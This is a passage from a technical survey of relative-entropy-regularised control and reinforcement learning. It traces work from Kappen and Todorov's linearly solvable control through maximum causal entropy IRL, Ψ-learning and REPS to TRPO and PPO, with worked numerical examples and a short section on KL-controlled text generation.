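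Noise plays the role of temperature in Kappen's theory, and the best strategy can change abruptly at a critical noise level. Kappen's longer paper *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* examines this effect. Suppose a particle on a line must end at either −1 or +1, has no preference between them, and has drift a = 0 and B = 1. With time T left and noise variance σ² per unit of time, the best force is

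u = ( tanh( x/(σ²T) ) − x ) / T

Let σ² = 1 and x = 0.5. With two units of time left, the force is about −0.13, which pushes the particle towards the middle. Choosing a target this early would waste effort, since noise may well carry the particle to the other side. With half a unit left, the force is +0.52, which pushes the particle towards +1. The change occurs at σ²T = 1.

### Relative entropy over whole trajectories

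Todorov's relative entropy appears at each step. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied it to the whole trajectory at once. The relative entropies of the individual steps add up to that of the trajectory, so the expected total cost is

KL( u(trajectory) || p(trajectory) ) + expected sum of q

This is a one-step problem in which the "answer" is an entire trajectory. Its solution is a Gibbs policy over trajectories:

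u*(trajectory) = p(trajectory) exp( −sum of q ) / Z

In the two-step example, one quarter of the passive runs reach the goal, so the controlled system reaches it with probability 0.25/0.352, or about 0.71. The probability of the first move is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with it. Todorov had already noted that the result has the form of a Bayesian posterior.

Kappen and colleagues wanted this form because it let them plan with existing inference programs. Many systems have several parts, such as the joints of an arm, that move independently when nobody controls them. The number of possible states of the whole system grows exponentially with the number of parts, but approximate inference can exploit the independence.

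They first tested the idea on stacking blocks, moving one block at a time to a neighbouring position. With four blocks and four positions, an exact method found a plan that spread the tower out and rebuilt it elsewhere. Moving the first block left or right was equally good, and the controller gave both moves the same probability. With six positions and 11 steps, the exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method, worked with four positions but failed to converge with more. The cluster variation method, a slower generalisation of belief propagation, found a correct plan in every case. It also handled 40 blocks on eight positions over 80 steps, taking about an hour of computation per step, though that problem was too large to check against an exact solution.

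The second test was a hunting game. Each hunter could catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, or two hunters could meet at a stag for a reward of 10. On a 5 by 5 grid with two hunters, the best policy was for each to take a hare at a penalty weight of 10, and for both to cooperate and catch the stag at a weight of 0.1. With ten hunters on a 20 by 20 grid, which has 400^10 joint states, belief propagation gave the same pattern, except that hunters too far from any stag still went for hares. The switch occurred near a weight of 1 and became sharper in larger games. Cooperation was also harder to compute, because belief propagation needed more iterations as the weight fell and sometimes did not converge.

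Kappen and colleagues' approach is faster than Toussaint and Storkey's expectation-maximisation method because it finds the best controller in a single backward pass. It is also less general, because it requires the control cost to be a relative entropy, while Toussaint and Storkey's method allows rewards to depend on the state and action in any way.

### Explaining observed behaviour

A third group arrived at exponential policies from the opposite direction, by asking what reward would explain behaviour that they had observed. This task, inverse reinforcement learning, has no unique answer, because many rewards and many policies can fit the same data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the possibilities with the principle of maximum entropy. They described each path by a list of features f, such as the distance on each type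 of road. Of all distributions over paths whose average features match those in the data, they took the one with the highest entropy. When each action has a certain outcome, this gives

P(path) = exp( θ·f(path) ) / Z(θ)

The weights θ are Lagrange multipliers for the matching conditions, and θ·f acts as the reward. Fitting raises the weight of each feature that is more common in the data than in the model's predictions and lowers the other weights.

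For example, suppose a driver has two routes to work, which take 20 and 25 minutes, and chooses the faster one on 80 percent of trips. Odds of 4 to 1 for a five-minute difference imply a reward of −(log 4)/5, or about −0.28, per minute. For two routes that differ by ten minutes, the model would predict odds of 16 to 1. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers and used it to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

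The entropy in this derivation represents what the observer does not know, not a cost to the driver of departing from a random walk. A driver who incurs such a cost and one who has reasons missing from the features could produce the same records, so a good fit does not show that people incur a relative-entropy cost.

When outcomes are random, weighting whole paths by the exponential of their reward can favor an action with a lower mean reward. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that earns 0 or 1.9 with equal probability, the gamble gets a probability of 0.59, although its mean reward is only 0.95. This happens because the weighting treats the gambler as partly able to choose the outcome.

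In 2010 Ziebart solved this with maximum causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The resulting policy follows from

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp( Q(s,a) )

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

V is the soft value. The equations take an ordinary average over chance outcomes and use exponentials only for the agent's choices. In the example, the probability of the gamble falls to 0.49, slightly below that of the certain reward. Todorov's equation takes the exponential before averaging over next states, which is correct for his problem because his controller chooses their probabilities. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) later presented the work of Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart as a single framework.

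### When the controller cannot set the odds

The main limit of linearly solvable control is its assumption that the controller can reshape the transitions freely. If a coin toss that the controller cannot influence decides between the goal and the pit, the expected cost is 1, but the linear equation still gives 0.566. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) made this their central objection to the earlier work.

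They showed that the problem also affects continuous systems that move in discrete steps. If the next state x is normally distributed with variance 1 and its cost is x²/2, the Gibbs solution has variance ½. A controller that can only push the system shifts the mean but leaves the variance at 1, so it cannot produce this solution. They also did not accept Todorov's conversion of ordinary problems as a general remedy, because it replaces a simple table of actions with a continuous problem and does not apply when the states or actions are continuous.

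Their own method leaves the system's transition probabilities P(x'|x,a) as they are. The relative entropy compares the new policy only with the previous one, and the reference moves after each round. With C(x,a) as the cost of an action and η as the inverse of the penalty weight, each round computes

Ψ(x,a) = log π_old(a|x) − η C(x,a) + Σ P(x'|x,a) Ψ̄(x')

Ψ̄(x) = log Σ exp( Ψ(x,a) )

π_new(a|x) = exp( Ψ(x,a) − Ψ̄(x) )

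When the initial policy is uniform, the first round gives the maximum causal entropy policy for the reward −ηC. Later rounds continue to lower the expected cost. Rawlik and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the policies approach the lowest possible cost if the initial policy gives every action some probability. This is stronger than the usual guarantee for expectation-maximisation. An earlier version of the work, *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), already proposed replacing one intractable problem with a series of solvable ones.

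Rawlik and colleagues also examined using the Bayesian posterior over actions as the next policy. Repeating this step minimises −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηC)], which favours risky policies when η is large. When they tested the method on swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, the cost varied more from run to run as η rose. With a small η, the policies performed about as well as those of a standard approximate method.

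A learning version, Ψ-learning, uses observed moves in place of known transition probabilities. After action a in state x leads to y with cost C, it makes the update

Ψ(x,a) ← Ψ(x,a) + α [ −ηC + γ Ψ̄(y) − Ψ̄(x) ]

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. For the best action in each state, Ψ converges to the optimal value, and for all other actions it falls without limit. On a grid where each move succeeded only 80 percent of the time, Ψ-learning reached the same accuracy as Q-learning with fewer samples. It thus kept the advantage that Z-learning had shown, without assuming control over the transitions.

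The second task was to keep the pole upright. Ψ-learning found a stabilising policy within 400 practice runs, while policy-gradient methods could not reliably learn from the same uninformed start. Even when Rawlik and colleagues started one of those methods, episodic natural actor-critic, from the policies that Ψ-learning had found after 400 runs, Ψ-learning improved faster and reached a lower cost. They had changed the cost function from the earlier benchmark to make learning from scratch easier, and they averaged over only ten trials. They also report that dynamic policy programming, which another group published in 2011, has the same update for problems with discrete states and actions, and they describe it as an independent discovery.

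Todorov pursued wider classes of linearly solvable problems. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) replaced relative entropy with the Rényi divergences, a family that includes relative entropy as a special case. Their *Linearly Solvable Markov Games* extended the approach to certain two-player games.

### The same recursion in text generation

Robots can rarely control their state transitions freely, but a language model can. Its state is the text so far, and the next state is that text plus the token the model generates, which is a word or part of a word. The model can therefore produce any distribution over next states. Jaques and colleagues later applied KL control to sequence models on this basis.

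If the reference model supplies the passive dynamics and a complete answer earns reward r, the desirability of a complete answer is exp(r/β). For unfinished text, it is

z(text) = Σ π0(token | text) z(text + token)

and the best model chooses each token with probability proportional to π0 times z. This is the Gibbs policy over complete answers, broken down into single tokens. The equation is exact but usually too large to solve: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. It also requires the model to write all of the text. If a user's replies or the results of a web search form part of it, the model no longer controls every transition.

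Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, make the recursion manageable by assuming that each token depends on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local rewards r(a,b) for moving from context a to context b. They derive

h_t(a) = Σ P(b|a) exp( r(a,b)/β ) h_{t+1}(b)

where P is the reference model and h equals 1 at the end of the answer. The best model moves from a to b with probability P(b|a) exp(r(a,b)/β) h_{t+1}(b) / h_t(a). This is Todorov's equation for a fixed number of steps, with h in place of z and −r/β in place of the state cost. For long answers, the probabilities away from the end settle to fixed values given by the principal eigenvector of the matrix P(b|a) exp(r(a,b)/β), just as in Todorov's solution for long-run average cost.

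Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the recursion to compare the Gibbs policy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the relative-entropy budget is δ per token and n = exp(mδ) for answers of m tokens, the per-token difference between the two methods vanishes as m grows. The number of samples required grows exponentially with answer length, reaching about 22,000 for a 100-token answer with a budget of 0.1 per token. They cite relative entropy policy search for the relative-entropy constraint, but cite neither Todorov nor Kappen.

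## Relative entropy policy search, 2001–2010

Most of the control methods described so far need a model of the system or a large number of trial runs. A robot learning a skill by practice usually has no model and cannot make many attempts, because each one takes time and can damage the machine. It must therefore improve its policy from a small batch of recorded attempts, then use the new policy to collect the next batch. Relative entropy policy search (REPS) uses a bound on relative entropy to limit how far the new policy's behaviour may depart from the recorded data. The resulting update is again a Gibbs policy.

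### What a greedy update throws away

The most obvious way to use a batch of attempts, adopting the action with the best average result in each state, can discard a better action by chance. Suppose a table-tennis robot has two strokes, one that succeeds 60 percent of the time and one that succeeds 40 percent. After five attempts with each, the worse stroke has a 17 percent chance of having the better record. A greedy robot would then drop the better stroke and collect no more data that could correct the mistake.

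Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, call this premature convergence and add a related problem, optimisation bias. If a robot has tried only bad actions in some state, the state looks bad. An update based on returns alone then steers the robot away from that state, so it never discovers that a good action was available there. Peters and colleagues trace the difficulty to the usual objective, expected return, which is defined without reference to the learner's data.

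Policy-gradient methods limit the damage from a bad update by taking small steps. They estimate how the expected return changes with each of the policy's parameters, then change the parameters slightly in the direction of steepest increase. This limits the damage only if a small change in the parameters also produces a small change in behaviour.

### The natural policy gradient

The direction of steepest increase depends on how one measures the length of a step. The ordinary gradient adds up the squared changes in the parameters, so merely expressing one parameter in different units changes the direction of the update. In 2001 Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring the change in the policy's probabilities instead. His measure is based on the Fisher information matrix:

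F = average of ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

The average runs over the states the policy visits and the actions it chooses there. The natural gradient is F⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. For a small parameter change d, the relative entropy between the new and old policies, averaged over the same states, is approximately ½ dᵀF d. By this measure, raising an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 is a bigger change than raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. With one alternative action, the relative entropies are about 0.0039 and 0.0002.

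Kakade connected this gradient with greedy updates. For a policy proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)), where φ lists features of the state and action, he proved that a very large natural-gradient step selects the best action according to a linear estimate of the returns, whereas a very large ordinary gradient step selects only an action that is better than average. His proof also implies that a natural-gradient step of size α multiplies each action's probability by exp(α f(s,a)), where f is the estimated advantage of the action over the policy's average, and then rescales the probabilities. This is the Gibbs update with the old policy as reference and a penalty weight of 1/α.

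The clearest of Kakade's experiments had two states, and the agent initially spent 80 percent of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by the time spent there, so the agent learned to stay in the first state faster than it learned to stay in the second. This left even less time for learning in the second state, whose share of the time fell to one part in ten million before the policy improved. With the natural gradient, the agent reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. Both calculations used exact gradients, and an agent estimating them from samples would hardly ever have visited the second state.

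He also tested the methods on the computer game Tetris. Greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then lost much of its gain, for reasons nobody had explained. The ordinary gradient made little progress. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly than the greedy method but did not get worse afterward. In a smaller version of the game, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

### A bound on the change in paths

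Kakade had averaged the Fisher matrices of the individual states, which was a reasonable choice but not an obvious one. Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a metric from the distribution over whole paths that a policy produces. The probability of a path is a product of the policy's choices and the system's transitions. The transitions are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

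log( new path probability / old path probability ) = Σ log( π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

Because the sum runs over the steps of the path, the relative entropy between the two path distributions is, to second order, ½ dᵀF d times the number of steps, with F as Kakade defined it. A natural-gradient step therefore gives the greatest first-order improvement for a small, fixed relative entropy between the new and old path distributions. Ghavamzadeh and Engel, in *Bayesian Policy Gradient*, give the practical motivation that the result of an update should not depend on how the policy is parameterized.

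The quadratic formula is accurate only near the old policy. In the three-answer example, it gives 0.164 for the update at β = 1, where the actual relative entropy is 0.252, and 0.655 for the update at β = 0.5, where the actual value is 1.106. Natural-gradient methods therefore need small steps and fresh data from the current policy. The user also has to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes learning slow or unstable.

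### Reward-weighted regression and PoWER

Dayan and Hinton's expectation-maximisation (EM) approach needs no step size, because each update solves a fitting problem outright. Peters and Schaal (2007) generalised it to robots in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*. Their task was to choose commands for all of a robot's joints so that its hand moves as required.

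Motor commands are continuous, so the robot cannot keep a separate probability for each one. Its policy can instead be a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. The M-step is then a least-squares regression from states to the commands the robot tried in them, with each attempt weighted by its reward. The robot thus learns to imitate its own attempts, especially the successful ones. Peters and Schaal also transformed the rewards before using them as weights, and adapted the transformation during learning to speed up convergence. An exponential transformation is common because it gives positive weights even when rewards are negative.

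Reward-weighted regression treats each command as a separate decision with an immediate reward. Kober and Peters (2008), in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, extended it to whole movements in an algorithm called PoWER, short for Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with Returns. A motor primitive is a movement, such as a swing of the arm, that a modest number of parameters describe. PoWER adds random noise to these parameters instead of to the motor commands. With a single parameter θ, its update is

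θ_new = θ_old + Σ R e / Σ R

where e is the noise at one time step, R is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and the sums run over all steps of all attempts. Suppose two one-step attempts used noise of +0.2 and −0.2 and earned 3 and 1. The update adds (0.6 − 0.2)/4 = 0.1 to θ. Because PoWER weights by the reward itself, it inherits the sensitivity to added constants described earlier.

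Kober and Peters used PoWER to teach a real robot arm to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In a longer account (2011), they compared PoWER with REINFORCE, policy gradients, a natural-gradient method and an episodic form of reward-weighted regression. PoWER performed best in simulation and on the robot.

Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, showed that PoWER is a special case of EM with sampled trajectories. They found that PoWER's fixed trajectory length was hard to choose because the best length varied between problems and even between starting points. Their version draws the length at random. In a simulated task where reward was rare, it found the reward more often than PoWER with a fixed length of 80 steps. They called their experiments preliminary.

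EM removes the step size, but nothing keeps the new policy close to the old one. If one attempt in ten earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, all the weight goes to that attempt, even if it succeeded by luck.

### The REPS optimisation problem

REPS combines the direct solution of EM with the relative-entropy bound that underlies the natural gradient. Peters (2007) had already described the idea in a technical report with the same title as the 2010 paper. The paper sets out the problem in terms of p(s,a), the long-run share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a. The data supply the corresponding share q(s,a) for past behaviour. REPS chooses p to maximise the average reward

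Σ p(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to three constraints:

KL(p || q) ≤ ε

Σ p(s,a) P(s'|s,a) φ(s') = Σ p(s,a) φ(s)

Σ p(s,a) = 1

The first constraint bounds the change in both the states visited and the actions taken. The second requires the average features to be the same before and after one step, which prevents the solution from simply assigning more time to good states. Here P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and φ(s) is a list of features of the state. If every state has its own feature, the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Using fewer features makes the problem easier to solve, but p may then describe a pattern of visits that no policy can produce. Peters and colleagues warn that the quality of the solution depends heavily on the features.

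To solve the problem, attach a multiplier η to the relative-entropy bound, a list of multipliers θ to the feature constraints and λ to the last constraint. Write V(s) = θ·φ(s) and define

δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s)

The Lagrangian is then

L = Σ p(s,a) [ δ(s,a) − η log( p(s,a) / q(s,a) ) − λ ] + ηε + λ

Differentiating with respect to each p(s,a), as in the one-step case, gives

p(s,a) = q(s,a) exp( δ(s,a)/η ) / Z, with Z = Σ q(s,a) exp( δ(s,a)/η )

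This is the Gibbs formula with the data as the reference, η in place of β and δ in place of the reward. Dividing p(s,a) by its sum over actions gives the new policy:

π(a|s) = q(s,a) exp( δ(s,a)/η ) / Σ q(s,b) exp( δ(s,b)/η )

Here the sum runs over the actions b available in state s. Substituting p back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual function

g(θ,η) = ηε + η log Σ q(s,a) exp( δ(s,a)/η )

which REPS minimises over θ and positive η. For any fixed p, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. Since g is the maximum of these linear functions, it is convex, and a standard optimiser can find its lowest value. (Peters and colleagues assert convexity for a version written in terms of 1/η. That version need not be convex, but it has the same minimum.)

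### The value function as a price

V acts as a value function in the solution, although the original problem does not include one. The Bellman error δ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Without the relative-entropy bound, the same derivation gives the classical Bellman equation for average reward, with λ as the average reward.

The simplest test problem in the paper shows how V works. There are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying earns 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and in this illustration moving earns nothing. An agent that chooses at random spends a quarter of its time on each combination of state and action, for an average reward of 0.75. At η = 1, the exponential weights are 2.718 for staying in state 1, 7.389 for staying in state 2 and 1 for each move. Rescaling gives shares of 0.225, 0.610,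 0.083 and 0.083, which raise the average reward to about 1.45. The agent moves equally often in both directions, so the stationarity constraint already holds and V can be zero in both states.

Now suppose that moving from state 1 to state 2 has a cost of 1. The weight of that move falls to 0.368, while the weight of the move back remains 1. The agent would then leave state 2 more often than it entered, which is impossible in the long run. Setting V(2) 0.5 higher than V(1) raises the first weight and lowers the second, making both 0.607. V thus adjusts the weights of moves into and out of each state, and minimising the dual finds the values of V at which entries and exits balance.

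In the original version of this example, the update also raises the probability of staying in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.73, even though the best policy always leaves. After five updates with η = 1, the agent's long-run average reward reaches 1.99, but an agent that starts in state 1 has less than a 1 percent chance of leaving at each step. The objective puts little weight on states that the agent rarely visits in the long run, even if it starts there.

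### How the bound sets the temperature

In EM with exponential weights, the user must choose the temperature or rely on a rule of thumb. In REPS, the user chooses ε and the dual finds η. The three-answer example shows this in reverse. It has only one state, so δ is simply the reward. If we set ε to 0.252, the relative entropy of the Gibbs policy at β = 1, the dual function is

g(η) = 0.252 η + η log( 0.70 + 0.25 exp(1/η) + 0.05 exp(2/η) )

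Its value is 0.958 at η = 0.5, 0.811 at η = 1 and 0.947 at η = 2. The minimum is at η = 1, where the value equals the expected reward of the Gibbs policy. The next batch of data will generally give a different η for the same ε.

### One iteration from samples

A robot does not know P(s'|s,a), so the practical algorithm replaces the sums with averages over recorded steps. One iteration proceeds as follows:

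1. Run the current policy π_k and record N steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'.
2. For each step, write the Bellman error r + θ·φ(s') − θ·φ(s) as a function of the unknown θ. If the same state and action occur several times, average their errors.
3. Minimise ηε + η log( (1/N) Σ exp(δ/η) ) over θ and η. The paper uses BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs only the function and its gradient.
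4. Multiply the old probability of each action by exp(δ/η) and rescale: π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp( δ(s,a)/η ).
5. Collect new data with π_{k+1} and repeat.

At the minimum in step 3, the slope with respect to θ is zero, so the weighted samples have the same average features before and after each step. As in the one-step case, the weights also use all the permitted relative entropy. The later copy, Peters, Mülling and Altun (2012), is the better source for the gradient formulas, because those printed in 2010 contain errors in the factors of η.

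If every recorded pair is different, the entropy of the weights is log N − ε, the same as if N exp(−ε) samples had equal weight and the rest had none. With 100 samples, an ε of 0.5 is equivalent to keeping 61 of them, and an ε of 1 to keeping 37. Peters and colleagues call relative entropy "loss of information" and advise choosing ε according to the problem and the number of samples, since a very large value can destroy the policy.

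The paper's first version of the algorithm can learn from data produced by another, unknown policy, because it needs only the counts q(s,a). Natural-gradient methods need further corrections to do this. The iterative version uses π_k instead of the counts, so it also defines the policy in states where the robot has not yet acted.

Replacing the average over next states with one observed next state introduces a bias when outcomes are random. The exponential then gives extra weight to lucky transitions, as in the earlier comparison between a certain reward and a gamble. Averaging over repeated visits reduces the bias, but in a continuous space a robot almost never visits the same state and action twice.

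### The 2010 experiments

Peters and colleagues first compared REPS with an ordinary policy gradient and a natural-gradient method on three small problems. The first was the two-state problem. The second was a chain of five states, where one action returns the agent to the start for a reward of 2. The other action moves it forward without reward until it reaches the last state, where it earns 10 at every step. An agent choosing at random has only a one in sixteen chance of making the four forward moves it needs in a row, so the immediate reward of 2 is a strong distraction. The third problem joins two such chains at their start, one with a reward of 10 at the end and the other with 5.

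All three methods began from the same random policies, and the results are averages over 150 runs. The experimenters tuned the settings of the two gradient methods for the best performance and added momentum to speed them up. REPS still earned the most reward on all three problems, followed by the natural gradient. However, the experimenters had made the double chain harder for methods that take small steps, to show the advantage of REPS.

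Peters and colleagues next compared REPS with SARSA on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. SARSA learns the value of each action from successive steps and then chooses actions by softmax. Both methods used the same features, and REPS learned significantly faster. The researchers argued that this was because SARSA takes longer to learn its values and because REPS multiplies its new weights by the previous policy, so actions that repeatedly do badly lose probability faster.

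The last experiment was a first step towards a robot that plays table tennis. The simulated robot had a large set of ready-made strokes, and a gating network chose among them based on the incoming ball. REPS trained the network with a reward of 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. When the initial policy succeeded about 24 percent of the time, learning could stall at about 39 percent. A better initial policy led to success rates of up to about 59 percent. A poster from the same year, *Reinforcement Learning by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, announced an application to a real robot, but the paper's results come from simulation.

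Peters and colleagues acknowledge that REPS appears to be sensitive to the initial policy, which matters because they set out to prevent premature convergence. Like any trust region, the bound limits each update but not the total change, so several updates can still remove most of the exploration. In the three-answer example, repeated updates with ε = 0.252 raise the probability of answer C from 0.05 to 0.21, 0.50 and 0.83, and the fourth can raise it to 1. This is the right result if the robot knows the rewards. But 20 draws from the initial policy have a 36 percent chance of containing no C, and a robot that estimates q by counting those draws will then never choose C. The bound also does not encourage the robot to try actions it has not yet seen.

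### The relation to reward-weighted regression

Peters and colleagues did not compare REPS with PoWER, because the version of REPS for whole attempts seemed equivalent to PoWER. They described the relation between REPS and the reward-weighted methods as "not yet fully understood". In their account, these older methods minimise KL(p || r q), where p and q are now distributions over whole attempts and r is the reward of an attempt. They called this superficially similar to maximising the average reward with a bound on KL(p || q).

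If r is replaced by the exponential weight exp(R/η), where R is the total reward of an attempt, the shortfall identity derived earlier shows that minimising this divergence is the same as maximising E[R] − η KL(p || q). The solution is the same distribution that REPS finds when its bound corresponds to the same η.

The account in the 2010 paper, however, reverses the direction of the fit. In reward-weighted regression and PoWER, the M-step is a forward-KL fit to the reweighted data. A Gaussian policy usually cannot match this target exactly, so it spreads out to cover all the successful attempts. If a robot can return a ball with a stroke to the left or to the right, a single Gaussian puts much of its probability on strokes in between, which miss.

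REPS with continuous actions has the same weakness. Its formula gives weights only for recorded attempts, so the robot still has to fit a policy to the weighted attempts, usually by the same weighted regression. For whole attempts from a single starting situation, REPS and exponentially weighted regression then make identical updates if they use the same η. When learning from individual steps, REPS subtracts V(s), so an ordinary action does not get a large weight just because it was taken in a good state.

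The fitting step also weakens the guarantee. If the averages are exact and the old policy is Gaussian, a Gaussian with the target's mean and covariance is no further from the old policy than the target is, so the bound still holds. With few samples, the bound can fail badly. For example, three attempts with a ten-parameter movement vary in at most two directions, so a Gaussian fitted to them has no spread in the other eight. Exploration in those directions therefore stops after one update, even though the weights satisfied the bound.

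## From robot learning to deep reinforcement learning, 2011–2025

The REPS update gives a weight to each recorded action, but a robot needs a policy that also covers situations it has not recorded. In the 2010s that policy was increasingly a neural network, which can rarely reproduce the weighted distribution exactly. Some researchers therefore computed the Gibbs policy on a set of samples and then fitted a network to it, while others trained the network directly on reward and kept only the limit on relative entropy.

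### Whole movements as single actions

Robotics researchers often avoided the problem by learning a few parameters per movement. In *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (2013), Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters described an episodic version of REPS, which treats a whole movement as one action. The robot draws a list of parameters w, such as the speed and angle of a stroke, carries out the movement and records its total return R. The situation s, such as the path of the incoming ball, may vary between attempts. Since the robot cannot choose the situation, the new distribution must have the same average situation features as the data. The solution is

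π_new(w|s) ∝ π_old(w|s) exp( (R(s,w) − V(s)) / η )

where V(s) is again a weighted sum of features, and a dual function sets both V and η. As in the original REPS, subtracting V(s) stops easy situations from taking most of the weight, so the robot also learns from its better attempts at hard balls.

A single Gaussian still averages a left stroke and a right stroke into one that misses. Hierarchical REPS, which Daniel, Neumann, Kroemer and Peters described at length in 2016, uses several options o, each with its own Gaussian, and a policy that chooses among them:

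π(w|s) = Σ π(o|s) π(w|s,o)

Even with the bound on relative entropy, every option could cover both strokes. Hierarchical REPS therefore also limits the average entropy of p(o|s,w), the probability that option o produced a given stroke. This entropy is log 2, or 0.693, if two options are equally likely to have produced the stroke, and 0.325 if one is nine times as likely as the other. Lowering the average reduces the overlap between options, so that each can specialise in one kind of stroke.

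The same bound can apply to distributions over whole paths. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) moves each agent's path distribution towards the optimal distribution while limiting its relative entropy from the previous one. The exact solution is a normalised, weighted geometric average of the optimal and previous distributions. A second step fits a parameterised policy to this average.

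### Trust region policy optimisation

A network that controls a robot from joint positions, or plays a game from screen images, has too many parameters for these methods. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm for such networks, known as TRPO. It starts from an exact formula for the expected discounted return U of a new policy:

U(π_new) = U(π_old) + Σ d_new(s) Σ π_new(a|s) A(s,a)

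Here d_new(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. A(s,a) is the advantage, the expected return from taking action a and then following the old policy, minus the old policy's expected return from that state. Nobody can measure d_new before running the new policy, so TRPO substitutes the old visits d_old. Call the result L(π_new). Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error that this causes:

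U(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × max over s of KL(π_old || π_new), with C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor. Maximising the right-hand side in every round would ensure that the return never falls. However, with γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. A relative entropy of just 0.01 then incurs a penalty of 396, while the advantages can add at most 100 to the return. The guarantee therefore requires extremely small steps.

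The practical algorithm drops the penalty and maximises L subject to an average limit:

average over s of KL( π_old(·|s) || π_new(·|s) ) ≤ δ

TRPO finds the natural-gradient direction, sets the step length from the KL limit δ, and then shortens the step if it exceeds that limit or doesn't improve the surrogate objective. All the experiments used δ = 0.01.

REPS bounds the relative entropy between joint distributions over states and actions, whereas TRPO bounds only the change in the choice of action within each state. A small change in action choice can greatly change which states the agent reaches. Suppose a walking robot stays upright at each step with probability 0.97, and an update raises this to 0.98. The relative entropy per step is about 0.002, but the chance of staying upright for 100 steps rises from 4.8 to 13.3 percent. REPS's bound would also cover this change in the states reached,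 but REPS requires a nonlinear optimisation in every round that TRPO avoids.

The KL also goes in the other direction, with the old policy first, so the exact solution to a one-state problem is the non-exponential formula for the forward penalty, not the Gibbs policy. With a limit as small as 0.01, the two solutions are nearly the same. In the three-answer example, the best policy has probabilities 0.639, 0.288 and 0.073 under KL(π_new || π_old) ≤ 0.01, and 0.639, 0.285 and 0.076 under KL(π_old || π_new) ≤ 0.01.

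In 2015, Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated swimming, hopping and walking. It learned all three, with results averaged over five runs. A natural-gradient method, whose fixed penalty weight was tuned for final performance, never learned to hop or walk forwards. TRPO also learned seven Atari games from screen images with a network of 33,500 parameters. In Q*bert, one version scored 7,732.5, against 1,952 for deep Q-learning, the best-known method at the time, and 18,900 for an expert human. In Breakout, it scored 34.2, against 168 for deep Q-learning. TRPO's Atari scores each came from a single run, although results varied substantially between runs.

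Later work brought the theory closer to the algorithm. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved an improvement bound that uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that one update can lower the expected return by at most √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1,400 times ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still starts from TRPO's original bound to train language-model agents.

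### Proximal policy optimisation

TRPO is complicated to program and does not suit every network architecture. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a family of simpler methods, known as PPO. The best-known version does not compute a relative entropy at all. For each recorded action it takes the ratio ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and maximises the average of

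min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, an action with an advantage of +1 contributes at most 1.2, so raising its probability by more than 20 percent gains nothing. An action with an advantage of −1 contributes at most −0.8, so lowering its probability by more than 20 percent also gains nothing. But if the second action has become 50 percent more likely, it contributes the full −1.5, and training can still lower its probability.

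Clipping removes the incentive to move further but does not prevent it. In the three-answer example, the advantages of A, B and C under the reference are −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65. Any policy that gives A at most 0.56, B at least 0.30 and C at least 0.06 maximises the clipped objective. Two such policies are (0.56, 0.38, 0.06) and (0, 0.30, 0.70), and the second has a relative entropy of 1.90 from the reference. The policy that training reaches depends on the optimiser, the step size and the number of passes over the data. REPS, by contrast, has a unique solution in this example for any bound small enough to constrain the policy.

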